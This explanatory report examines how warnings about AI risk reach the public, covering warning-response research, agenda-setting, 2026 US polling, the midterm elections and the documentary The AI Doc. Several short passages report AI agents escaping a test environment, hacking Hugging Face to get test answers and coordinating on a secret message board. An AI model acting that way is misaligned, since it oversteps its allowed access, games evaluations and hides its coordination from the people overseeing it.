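# How warnings about AI risk reach, or fail to reach, a mass audience

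## What has to happen for a warning to reach the public

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come mostly from researchers, the staff and heads of the companies that build it, and a few non-profit organisations. Few members of the public read what these people write. Those who hear of the danger hear of it from news reports, films, podcasts, online video and one another. A specialist's warning has to pass through several steps before it worries a voter, and it can fail at any of them.

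### What the warnings are about

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The gravest fear is that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves and lose control of them. The best-known warning of existential risk from AI is a single sentence from 2023 that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the sentence in full.

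How would control slip away? In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with one answer. The companies, they wrote, believe they could be close to automating AI research itself. AI that does AI research would help to produce better AI, which would do the research faster still, and capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The speed of recent progress is part of the case. In four years, according to Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. (Dario Amodei heads one of those companies, Anthropic, so he knows the subject well and also has a commercial stake in it.)

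Other warnings concern people who would use AI to do harm on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, included AI-designed biological weapons in his list of dangers (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*). Such a catastrophe would not necessarily be existential, because civilisation could recover even if the attack killed a great many people.

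Present harms are the damage AI already does: fraud with cloned voices, biased decisions about loans or job applicants, harm to children, and lost jobs. Job loss can also be a forecast. A translator whose clients have switched to software has suffered a present harm, but the claim that AI will replace most office workers is a prediction, though not necessarily one that involves deaths. A film about teenagers and chatbots could draw an enormous audience without telling viewers about the extinction argument. Similarly, when people tell a pollster they worry about AI, they may be worried about their wages.

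Researchers disagree about how likely the existential outcomes are. That dispute is separate from the question of how warnings reach the public, since a mistaken warning has to pass through the same stages as a sound one.

### The stages a warning passes through

The closest account of this process comes from research on emergencies. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) reviews how people respond to an accident at a nuclear power plant, drawing on work about floods, earthquakes, tornadoes and toxic chemicals. In this account, people hear a warning, understand it, believe it and accept that it applies to them before they decide what to do and act. Theories of persuasion describe a similar sequence. The psychologist William McGuire counted twelve steps in the processing of a persuasive message, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative,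 a site on media and development.

A warning about AI usually arrives as an article, a film or a video, without a siren or an evacuation route, so six stages describe it better than the stages of an emergency warning do. Someone makes the warning, a distributor or platform carries it, people see it, they believe it, they remember it, and they rank it against their other worries. The losses compound from stage to stage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 in 100 adults see a film, half of those believe it, and half of the believers still remember it a year later. That leaves just over 1 adult in 100 at the final stage, where people rank AI against other worries such as the rent.

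Some warnings never get outside the organisation where they start. A person who sees a danger may fear being wrong or losing their job, and an organisation may overlook its own evidence. Before its models breached another company's systems, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, missed or failed to act on several signs that they were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Embarrassment can also keep people quiet. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers of the extinction statement wrote in its preamble that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they kept the text short to overcome that obstacle.

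Next, the warning has to get past gatekeepers, the people or firms that decide whether a work is funded, bought, broadcast or promoted. Mileti and Peek describe a similar arrangement even for nuclear accidents, where the plant has no direct way to warn the public and state, city or county officials usually decide whether to do so. For a documentary, the gatekeepers are financiers, festival programmers, distributors and buyers at streaming services. Online, much of the job falls to a recommendation system, the software that selects which videos or posts a platform shows each user. A gatekeeper can refuse a work, or accept it and then spend nothing on promoting it.

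Even when a work is available, people may not watch it because they have other things to watch. Those who do watch are seldom a cross-section of the public, because of self-selection, the tendency of people who already care about a subject to be the ones who watch or read about it. Daniel Roher discussed his 2026 film, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). Someone who chooses a film with that title was probably already interested in AI, so a researcher who surveys only the audience learns little about how the film would affect anyone else.

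Whether people believe a warning depends heavily on who gives it and whether the sources agree. Mileti and Peek recommend a mix of scientists, reputable organisations and public officials, because people differ over whom they trust. They also recommend that a warning say what the hazard is, where it is, how much time people have, what they should do and who is issuing the warning. The extinction statement has a strong source but is weak on almost everything else. It gives no date, doesn't explain how AI would kill anyone, and offers no advice that an ordinary reader could follow. The comparison is only partly fair, because their recommendations are meant for emergencies that unfold over hours or days and that people can escape by leaving or staying indoors. But it suggests why someone might hear the statement, respect the signatories and still not know what to make of it.

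Conflicting messages have less predictable effects. Mileti and Peek report that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of the evacuees cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason. AI warnings also send a conflicting message, because some of the people who say the technology could end humanity are building it. A listener might conclude that the talk of danger is marketing, or that things are worse than the companies admit, and the Three Mile Island evacuation doesn't show which reaction is more likely.

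People then forget the warning, and the usual remedy is to repeat it. They tolerate a lot of repetition when a threat is visible. For weeks after Mount St Helens became active, most residents around it checked the radio at least four times a day. People normally watch a film only once, but they can keep the opinion it gave them after forgetting the film itself, so a test of recall can understate the film's effect.

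The last obstacle is that people have other concerns competing for their attention. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone, and remember exactly why, but still vote based on the price of food.

### Awareness, concern and salience

Surveys measure different points along this path, and reports of them often run the points together.

A person is aware of a risk if they have heard of it and can name it, whether or not they worry about it. Someone who can explain that some scientists expect AI to escape human control is aware of that risk, even if they think the idea is nonsense.

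People count as concerned about a risk if they say, when asked, that they are worried about it. This includes a woman who ticks "very concerned" in a poll but has not otherwise thought about AI all month.

Salience is how high a person ranks a risk, unprompted, among everything else they care about. The polling company Gallup (2026) measures something close to it by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers don't read out a list, so respondents have to come up with their own answers. In June 2026, 36% of Americans named an economic problem; by September the figure in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series was 31%. Economic troubles were the most common answer across the 107 countries that Gallup polled in 2025, according to Semafor's *Economic worries top list of world's concerns, report finds* (2026).

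Gallup's wording slightly understates concern about slow or future dangers. A respondent who expects an AI catastrophe in ten years could sincerely name inflation as the most important problem "today". A low score is good evidence that a risk is not at the front of people's minds, but weaker evidence that they would refuse to act on it.

### Framing and agenda-setting

Framing a story means selecting some facts and voices over others, which can promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. This definition follows the communication scholar Robert Entman, who listed those four elements in 1993. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the passage.

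In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) stressed that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass a test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That account presents the problem as a tool that pursued its goal too literally. Axios led with the warning signs that OpenAI had missed, which suggests that the company was careless and needs better internal safeguards. Amodei cited the incident as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. All three accounts can be accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get a different idea of what had gone wrong depending on which it was.

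Agenda-setting is the media's influence on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) named the idea and first tested it, using the 1968 US presidential campaign in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Between 18 September and 6 October, interviewers questioned 100 registered voters who had not definitely decided how to vote and so were presumably the most open to campaign news. They asked each voter to name the main things the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, the researchers collected coverage from the nine sources that supplied nearly all the town's political news: four regional newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening broadcasts of NBC and CBS. They sorted the coverage and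 the voters' answers into the same categories and compared the emphasis in the two.

For major news items, the correlation between media emphasis and voters' emphasis was +.967, where +1 means the two rise and fall exactly together. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters were just following news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the priorities of the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their preferred party.

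The paper's tables list only five substantive issues, and a very high correlation is easier to get from a few points than from many. Correlations for single outlets varied widely, down to .30 for major items in *Time*. The study compared voters as a group with the news as a whole, at one moment, so it could not show whether a story changed any individual's priorities. McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations did not prove the effect.

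They answered the objection that voters and journalists were simply reacting to the same events. Few voters ever see a presidential candidate in person, so most could follow the campaign only through the media, directly or at second hand. If that argument is right, it should apply at least as strongly to existential risk from AI, because hardly anyone has watched a frontier model being tested. It applies less well to job loss or fraud, which people can experience directly.

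McCombs and Shaw quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Later researchers blurred that boundary by studying which attributes of an issue the media make prominent. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) acknowledge in *Agenda-Setting Research* that this brought agenda-setting closer to framing.

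### Suppression and under-circulation

When a warning reaches few people, those who made it sometimes suspect that somebody suppressed it. Suppression is a decision to withhold a work or limit its reach because of its content or whom it offends. Under-circulation means that a work reaches far fewer people than it could, for any reason, including weak demand. Suppression can cause it, but so can a small marketing budget, a bad release date or a dull film.

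If 20,000 people see a documentary about AI risk, that figure alone cannot show whether the film was suppressed, or even whether it reached fewer people than it could have. The distributor may have dropped it to please a business partner, or may have liked it but had no money to promote it. It may also be that only about 20,000 people would ever choose to watch such a film, in which case it reached its full audience.

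Showing that a warning was suppressed requires evidence about the decision and its motive, such as an internal message, testimony from someone in the room, or a signed deal that collapsed just after a complaint. For under-circulation, it is more useful to compare the work with something similar, such as a film that did much better with a proper release. Rejection is also ordinary. McCombs and Shaw estimated that a newspaper used about 15% of the material available on any given day, and editors presumably left out nearly all of the rest for reasons unrelated to fear or favour. But gatekeepers seldom write down a discreditable motive, so a lack of documents does not prove they had none. They may also be partly responsible for weak demand, since people do not ask for films on subjects they have never heard of.

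### Events that put AI risk in the news

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that members of the public could try for themselves. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* later linked the warnings of 2023 to the rise of ChatGPT and similar systems.
- 22 March 2023: An open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months; it has since gathered 31,810 signatures. The institute explained in a follow-up, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research.
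- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence extinction statement, with signatures from the prize-winning AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. The public "deserves to know what the stakes are", Hendrycks told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, an incident that OpenAI (2026) described in a public notice on 21 July. Outside investigators later examined how the agents had coordinated the attack on a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).
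- 12 September 2026: Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up, and proposed outside evaluators with employee-level access, common standards among companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments, as set out in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, backed him the same day, as reported by Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, and Hassabis also voiced support, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

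## What the public knows and fears about AI

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast and was bad for society, but far fewer mentioned it when asked what mattered to their vote.

### How far concern has spread

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 37% were more concerned. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that this share was 52% in a survey of 3,488 adults conducted on 22–28 June 2026. In the same survey, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally.

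Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise in concern came in the first two years. ChatGPT and the extinction statement both came out in that period, so nobody can tell from the series how much of the rise came from warnings and how much from people trying the chatbot. Adults under 30 have kept getting more worried, and in 2026, for the first time, a majority (55%) were more concerned than excited.

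Pew's question records which way people lean but not how strongly. Someone who leaned towards concern in 2023 and has since become terrified would give the same answer both times. This may partly explain why other pollsters have found a large rise in concern more recently. In a Quinnipiac University phone poll of 1,397 adults in mid-March 2026, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points to 70%. In Pew's polling, the share who thought AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

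### Before and after the summer of 2026

Polls don't clearly show whether the break-in at Hugging Face in July, or the call by AI company heads in September to slow down, changed people's minds. A clean test would put the same question to similar samples in June and October, but pollsters mostly asked about different things.

YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults for CBS on 13–15 May, before the break-in, and two-thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not make sure that AI was used appropriately (CBS News, 2026). In a second YouGov survey, of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). There is no May figure for the same worry, so the September result can't show that the summer's events caused it. Both surveys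 also found wide concern about job losses.

Two Ipsos polls seem to show a ten-point rise in fourteen months in the share of people who think AI is bad, but the rise could come entirely from pushing undecided people to choose. In August 2025, 47% of more than 4,400 adults said in a poll for Reuters that AI was bad for humanity, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. In October 2026, 57% said in a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* that AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Less than a third of respondents in 2025 disagreed that AI was bad for humanity, so over a fifth took neither side, whereas nearly everyone in 2026 chose "good" or "bad". Among only those who took a side in 2025, at least 58% said AI was bad.

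Americans grew more concerned about AI's effect on the environment over the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), which drew on a poll by the Associated Press, the research organisation NORC and the University of Chicago. This concern, which has little to do with rogue AI, shows the clearest change of any subject polled more than once.

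Concern rose between 2021 and mid-2026, but the evidence that it rose further over the summer is weak. Awareness is harder to judge because the questionnaire lists the danger. A respondent who had never thought about human extinction from AI can read the phrase, find it plausible and tick "high risk". These polls are therefore very little help in estimating how many people could have named the risk beforehand.

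### Which fears lead

In the October 2026 poll, Ipsos asked people to judge several possible consequences of AI's growth. These shares saw a "high risk" of each:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
- the elimination of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- greater economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

Hacking may have ranked first because of the news from July, but the ranking also depends on which fears the pollster listed. In the Reuters poll of August 2025, the most common worry, shared by 77%, was that rival countries would use AI to cause "political chaos", for instance with faked videos. Another 71% worried that AI would put large numbers of people permanently out of work. Job loss came second in both polls and is probably the public's steadiest fear.

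Extinction came last in October, but a third of the population still rated it a high risk. About as many saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34%). It is less certain what people meant by "high risk", because Ipsos attached no number to it. A person who thinks there is a 5% chance of everyone dying could reasonably call that high, while another might give the same answer out of general dislike of AI.

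Survey questions about keeping AI under control draw much more agreement than questions about extinction. About 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a report on an AP-NORC poll from October 2026. The wording partly explains the high figure, because people can want AI kept under control without believing that it will otherwise escape. The figure is good evidence that the public would accept the goal AI safety researchers argue for, but not that the public shares their forecast.

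### Differences by age, party and country

Young people used to worry less about AI than older people, but by most measures they no longer do. In the October Ipsos poll, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Pew found that the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, which brought them level with the middle-aged. CBS News got a slightly different result in May, when most young people expected job losses but were somewhat less likely to than their elders. Young people are also the heaviest users of AI, so familiarity hasn't reassured them much.

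Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do. Ipsos found that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for society. 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may partly explain the gap, though Republicans are also more likely to say that AI is good for them personally. CBS News, however, reported in September that views did not closely follow age or party, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

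All of these figures are American. A 2021 academic survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries found mostly worry and futuristic expectations in the richer ones, such as Australia, Canada and France, and more enthusiasm in developing countries. South Koreans stood out for stressing AI's practical uses. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey in its literature review. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the contrast may have changed since.

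Gallup's 2025 survey of 107 countries offers newer evidence of which problems are most salient outside the United States. On average, 23% of adults named the economy, more than double the share for work, politics or security, the next most common answers, according to Newsbomb's *Gallup*. AI's average share must therefore have been less than half the economy's. The United States was unusual mainly because about a third of Americans named politics and government, according to WTOP News' *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026).

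### Where experts and the public part ways

Brauner and colleagues, at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts and found that the public was more frightened of AI. News stories about AI pioneers who fear extinction can leave the opposite impression. Each person rated 15 short scenarios drawn at random from a set of 71, which ran from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". They judged how likely, risky and beneficial each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall.

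The experts thought the scenarios were more likely than the public did, and saw less risk and more benefit in them. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgements than the public did. The two groups had similar views on medical diagnosis and criminal use of AI, but were far apart on letting AI decide court cases or make political decisions. Part of that disagreement could be about who should hold power in a society, which knowing more about how AI works wouldn't settle.

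An average over 71 scenarios can also hide a minority who are very worried about a few of them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning about catastrophe directly. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.) Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that human-surpassing AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The first two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both of those statements. Experts, like everyone else, will endorse concern in general more readily than any particular forecast.

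Field's respondents divided roughly into those who saw AI as a tool that people can switch off and those who saw it as an agent that might resist. The first group knew less about safety research. Of all the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name of this idea, which is that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field thinks this suggests that explaining the basic concepts would help. That's possible, but people who already find the risk far-fetched have little reason to read about it, and his correlation is consistent with both explanations.

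Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and he recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship. Both expert studies predate the events of 2026. A much larger survey that Field cites, of thousands of authors at a leading machine-learning conference, found that roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. A third of Americans see a high risk of extinction, which suggests that researchers and the public may be closer on the worst outcome than on AI in general. The questions are too different to measure the gap.

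### The same public, asked in different ways

Small changes in wording can greatly change a poll's results. In October 2026 Pew and Gallup both asked registered voters how important the economy was to their vote. Pew reported that 84% called it "very important", while 50% told Gallup it was "extremely important", according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. Gallup offered "very important" as a lower option, and many of its respondents presumably chose it. A reader who saw only the percentages might think that concern about the economy had fallen by 34 points.

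Whether the pollster brings the subject up matters even more for AI. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports a survey of 28 September to 4 October in which half of adults were "very concerned" about AI's role in the economy. This was the usual prompted question, so respondents could say they were very concerned about AI without choosing it over other issues. Large majorities were also very concerned about petrol, food, healthcare and housing.

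An open question such as "What worries you about AI?" doesn't list dangers, but it still supplies the topic, so it can show which fear comes to mind first but not whether the person ever thinks about AI at other times. Ron Theusch, a lorry driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his number one concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He went on to mention *The Terminator* and its murderous robots, and said he didn't know where it would all land. If a questionnaire had included a box for extinction, he might have ticked it, but an interviewer who noted only his first answer would have recorded a worry about jobs.

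The hardest test is a question that doesn't mention AI. Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026) reports that when Pew asked voters an open-ended question about their priorities in October, the economy came first and government ethics second, with 9%. AI ranked below both, so at most 9% of voters can have named it, and possibly far fewer did. On election day, pollsters instead had voters choose the most important issue facing the country from a list. About 4 in 10 chose the economy and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The flaw in this format is that voters can't choose an issue the pollster left off the list.

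The table shows these results alongside the figure for AI as a voting issue from Hartig (2026), *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*.

| What people had to do | Source and date | Result for AI | What came top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how concerned they are about AI's role in the economy | Pew Research Center, 28 Sept–4 Oct 2026; 5,062 adults | 50% "very concerned" | Petrol and energy prices, 74% |
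| Give their reasons for concern about AI | Pew Research Center, on 2021 | Job loss among the top reasons | – |
| Rate how important each issue is to their vote | Hartig, 28 Sept–4 Oct 2026; registered voters | 44% "very important" | Economy, 84% |
| Choose the country's most important issue | PBS News, 3 Nov 2026; voters | At most about 30%, shared with all other remaining issues | Economy, about 40% |
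| Name their priorities in their own words | Vanguard, Oct 2026; voters | 9% or less | Economy |

The share of the public expressing concern about AI falls from half in the table's first row to less than a tenth in its last. Someone could therefore quote the top of the table to show that the public is alarmed, or the bottom to show that it is indifferent.

Answers to open-ended poll questions change when an event is big enough. In the month after the 11 September 2001 attacks, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's top problem, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). In August 2026, a month after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, Americans still mostly named the economy and the government.

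### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

AI mattered more in the midterms than its place at the bottom of that table suggests. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,917 registered voters, 44% of whom called AI "very important" to their vote. That is a respectable share for an issue that hardly featured in politics a few years earlier. The share was 54% among those who backed Democratic candidates and 34% among those who backed Republicans. In September, another pollster, Emerson, found AI regulation among the most important factors in voting decisions, alongside the war with Iran, jobs, tariffs, petrol prices and immigration.

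The AI issue that voters met most directly was the data centre, the warehouse of computers on which AI runs. Over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, and big majorities opposed having one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns. Local measures to restrict them won the vast majority of the time. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. (The institute favours free markets. It would leave these decisions to local communities and opposes a national ban.)

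"Major factor" is a broad category, though, and voters could choose it for more than one issue. In the same exit poll, roughly nine in ten voters said government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). Most Republicans opposed a data centre near them, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so for many of them the objection wasn't strong enough to change their vote.

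Opposition to data centres is also only loosely related to the dangers that AI researchers warn of. When Quinnipiac asked in March why people objected to them, the main reasons were electricity costs, water use and noise. Voters who think AI will do more harm than good are more likely to oppose them. But a country could satisfy most of these voters by moving its data centres to remote deserts, which wouldn't make AI any safer, so campaigners on existential risk would be wrong to count every vote against a data centre as a vote for their cause.

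### Wanting regulation and voting on something else

Many people want governments to restrict AI, but few of them vote based on the issue. One reason is that people can support regulation in a poll without having to give anything up. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people gave high importance to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control, and most also wanted to limit environmental harm and grow the economy. These aims can conflict, since a strict limit on new AI models might slow growth. The poll doesn't show which aim people would give up. YouGov's respondents in September wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

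Another reason is that people deal with prices every day. When the news service Center Square asked voters to pick their top three issues from a list of 21, inflation came first, with 46%, while 13% chose the national debt and government spending, according to Rowland (2026), in *Poll*. The government was already paying more in interest on its debt than it spent on defence. Karlyn Bowman, a scholar of public opinion, explained that issues like the debt are abstract and that "people don't think about them in their daily lives". She wasn't talking about AI, but her explanation would also account for why electricity bills and jobs have reached more people as AI issues than extinction has.

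Voters may also see no way to act on their concern. Few Americans think either major party is better at handling AI, so a person who badly wants it regulated may not know whom to vote for. Voters could act more easily on data centres, because candidates took sides and some places put the question on the ballot. Even a worried person can feel powerless over the larger danger. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," Theusch said.

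## How documentaries present AI risk

Documentary makers were filming technologists' warnings about AI long before most people had used it. Chris Paine interviewed Elon Musk and others for *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), which came out more than four years before ChatGPT, so viewers had little experience by which to judge the warnings. Directors in 2026 faced an audience that had used chatbots and mostly thought AI was bad for society, but had no settled view of what the worst danger was or who was to blame for it.

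*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, was the most ambitious of that year's films. It opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026, and 86% of its 57 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were positive. The harshest criticism came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, who complained in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (Techdirt, 2026) that the film hid how extreme some of its pessimists are.

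### An expectant father as narrator

Roher narrates the film himself. His wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, is pregnant, and he goes from expert to expert asking what AI is and whether this is a good time to have a child. He told the Associated Press that he was a proxy for every "regular person" trying to understand what was going on. Ted Tremper, a producer, said the film assumes "zero knowledge of the subject matter". His 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, followed it without trouble.

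The pregnancy in Roher's documentary makes the danger less abstract, because a baby is easier to picture than human extinction. *Could AI Make This Documentary?* (Bui) reports that some of the pessimists Roher meets think society has five to ten years left, so the disaster they expect would come while his son was still at primary school. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI would kill everyone, advises against having more children. The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) notes in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること* that other safety researchers visibly dodge the question of whether to have children, which viewers might well find more alarming than a probability.

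The same device makes it harder to see who is responsible. An expectant father can worry and decide whether to have children, but he has no say over what OpenAI trains next, so AI can seem to him like something no one controls. When Roher asks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about becoming a parent, Altman replies, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." The audience at the Sundance Film Festival half laughed and half gasped, according to Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*. The answer presents Altman as another expectant father with a child at stake, even though he can influence which models his company builds.

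Accounts of how the film began don't quite match the story on screen. Bui writes that Roher conceived it when he learned that Lindy was pregnant, but Roher said at Sundance that the producers had asked him to join and that he had first refused. According to Techdirt, the producers said on a podcast that Tristan Harris approached them about AI after the release of ChatGPT, and that they settled on the subject after watching his presentation *The AI Dilemma*. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of technology, and he appears in the film as an expert. Roher's fear can still be entirely sincere, and the blogger thezvi, in *Movie Review*, thinks the film works only because it is "centrally real". But a viewer who knew that Harris had helped to start the project might judge what he says a little differently.

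### From the pessimists to the chief executives

For roughly the first third of the film, Roher listens to people who fear AI. The Bulwark's *How to Be Optimistic About the AI Apocalypse* describes how he then calls in the optimists from the top of an animated mountain that stands for his anxiety. They include Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who expects AI to give people extraordinary powers. Roher cheers up, hears from people worried about everyday harms, and eventually questions the heads of the AI companies.

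Because the film starts with extinction, everything afterwards tends to sound like a response to it. The optimists mostly offer benefits to weigh against the risk, such as cures for diseases or freedom from dull work, rather than refuting the pessimists. That could leave viewers thinking that the future must be either wonderful or fatal. Roher does interview critics who dislike this framing, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and the film covers suicides linked to ChatGPT and sexual images made with AI. But viewers have to fit those harms into an argument that began with extinction.

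Roher's questions to the chief executives matter because they have the greatest power to change what happens. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all sat for interviews. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined. Silverstein says Musk also declined, while Techdirt says he agreed but never showed up. According to yomoyomo, when Roher begs Altman to promise that all this will go well, Altman immediately replies that he can't. When Roher asks what the companies will do to keep people safe, Altman says they will test each new model carefully, release it gradually and see whether it is safe before taking the next step. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes this exchange in its guide to the film and objects that the approach amounts to releasing ever more capable systems and hoping for the best.

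Amodei compares AI to a train, telling Roher, "You can't step in front of the train and stop it" (Liedtke, 2026, *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk*). On this view, competition is to blame, not any individual. The argument has some merit, because a company that stopped alone might fall behind. Someone who took the comparison at face value would conclude that nothing could be done. MIRI also accepts that no chief executive could end the race alone, but it concludes that governments should negotiate a halt.

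The team spoke to about 140 people in advance and filmed more than 40, which produced some 3,300 pages of transcripts. Even if Roher had cut the animation and every scene of his home life, the 104-minute film would have given each interviewee only two and a half minutes on average. Having so many experts on screen makes it hard to dismiss the worry as one crank's opinion. But two and a half minutes is rarely enough to explain their reasoning, so viewers new to the subject have to judge the speakers largely by their job titles and how confident they sound.

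The team spent years building trust and talking off the record to reach the chief executives. Tremper sent more than 80 emails to industry leaders and got six replies. Several reviewers thought Roher went too easy on his guests. The way he got the interviews may be part of the reason, but playing a naive narrator also makes it hard to question guests closely.

### Handmade pictures and a call to action

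Tyrell told the Associated Press that the filmmakers wanted an "anti-digital" look, so the film uses drawings from Roher's notebook and stop-motion animation. Silverstein found that the playful animations made complex ideas easier to follow and lightened a heavy film. The animations also keep attention on human feelings, since a drawing of a mountain can show how frightened Roher is but not how an AI system would come to kill anyone.

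Near the end, Roher arrives at the word "apocaloptimist", by which he means that AI could bring both catastrophe and enormous benefits, and that people can still steer between them. The film closes with the question of what we are going to do and a QR code that sends viewers to a website. Harris, whose call to action ends the film, hopes people will watch it with friends, colleagues or a church group and that a mass movement will follow. Roher takes more modest steps himself, telling Bui that he buys from companies whose values he shares and votes for politicians who are doing something about AI.

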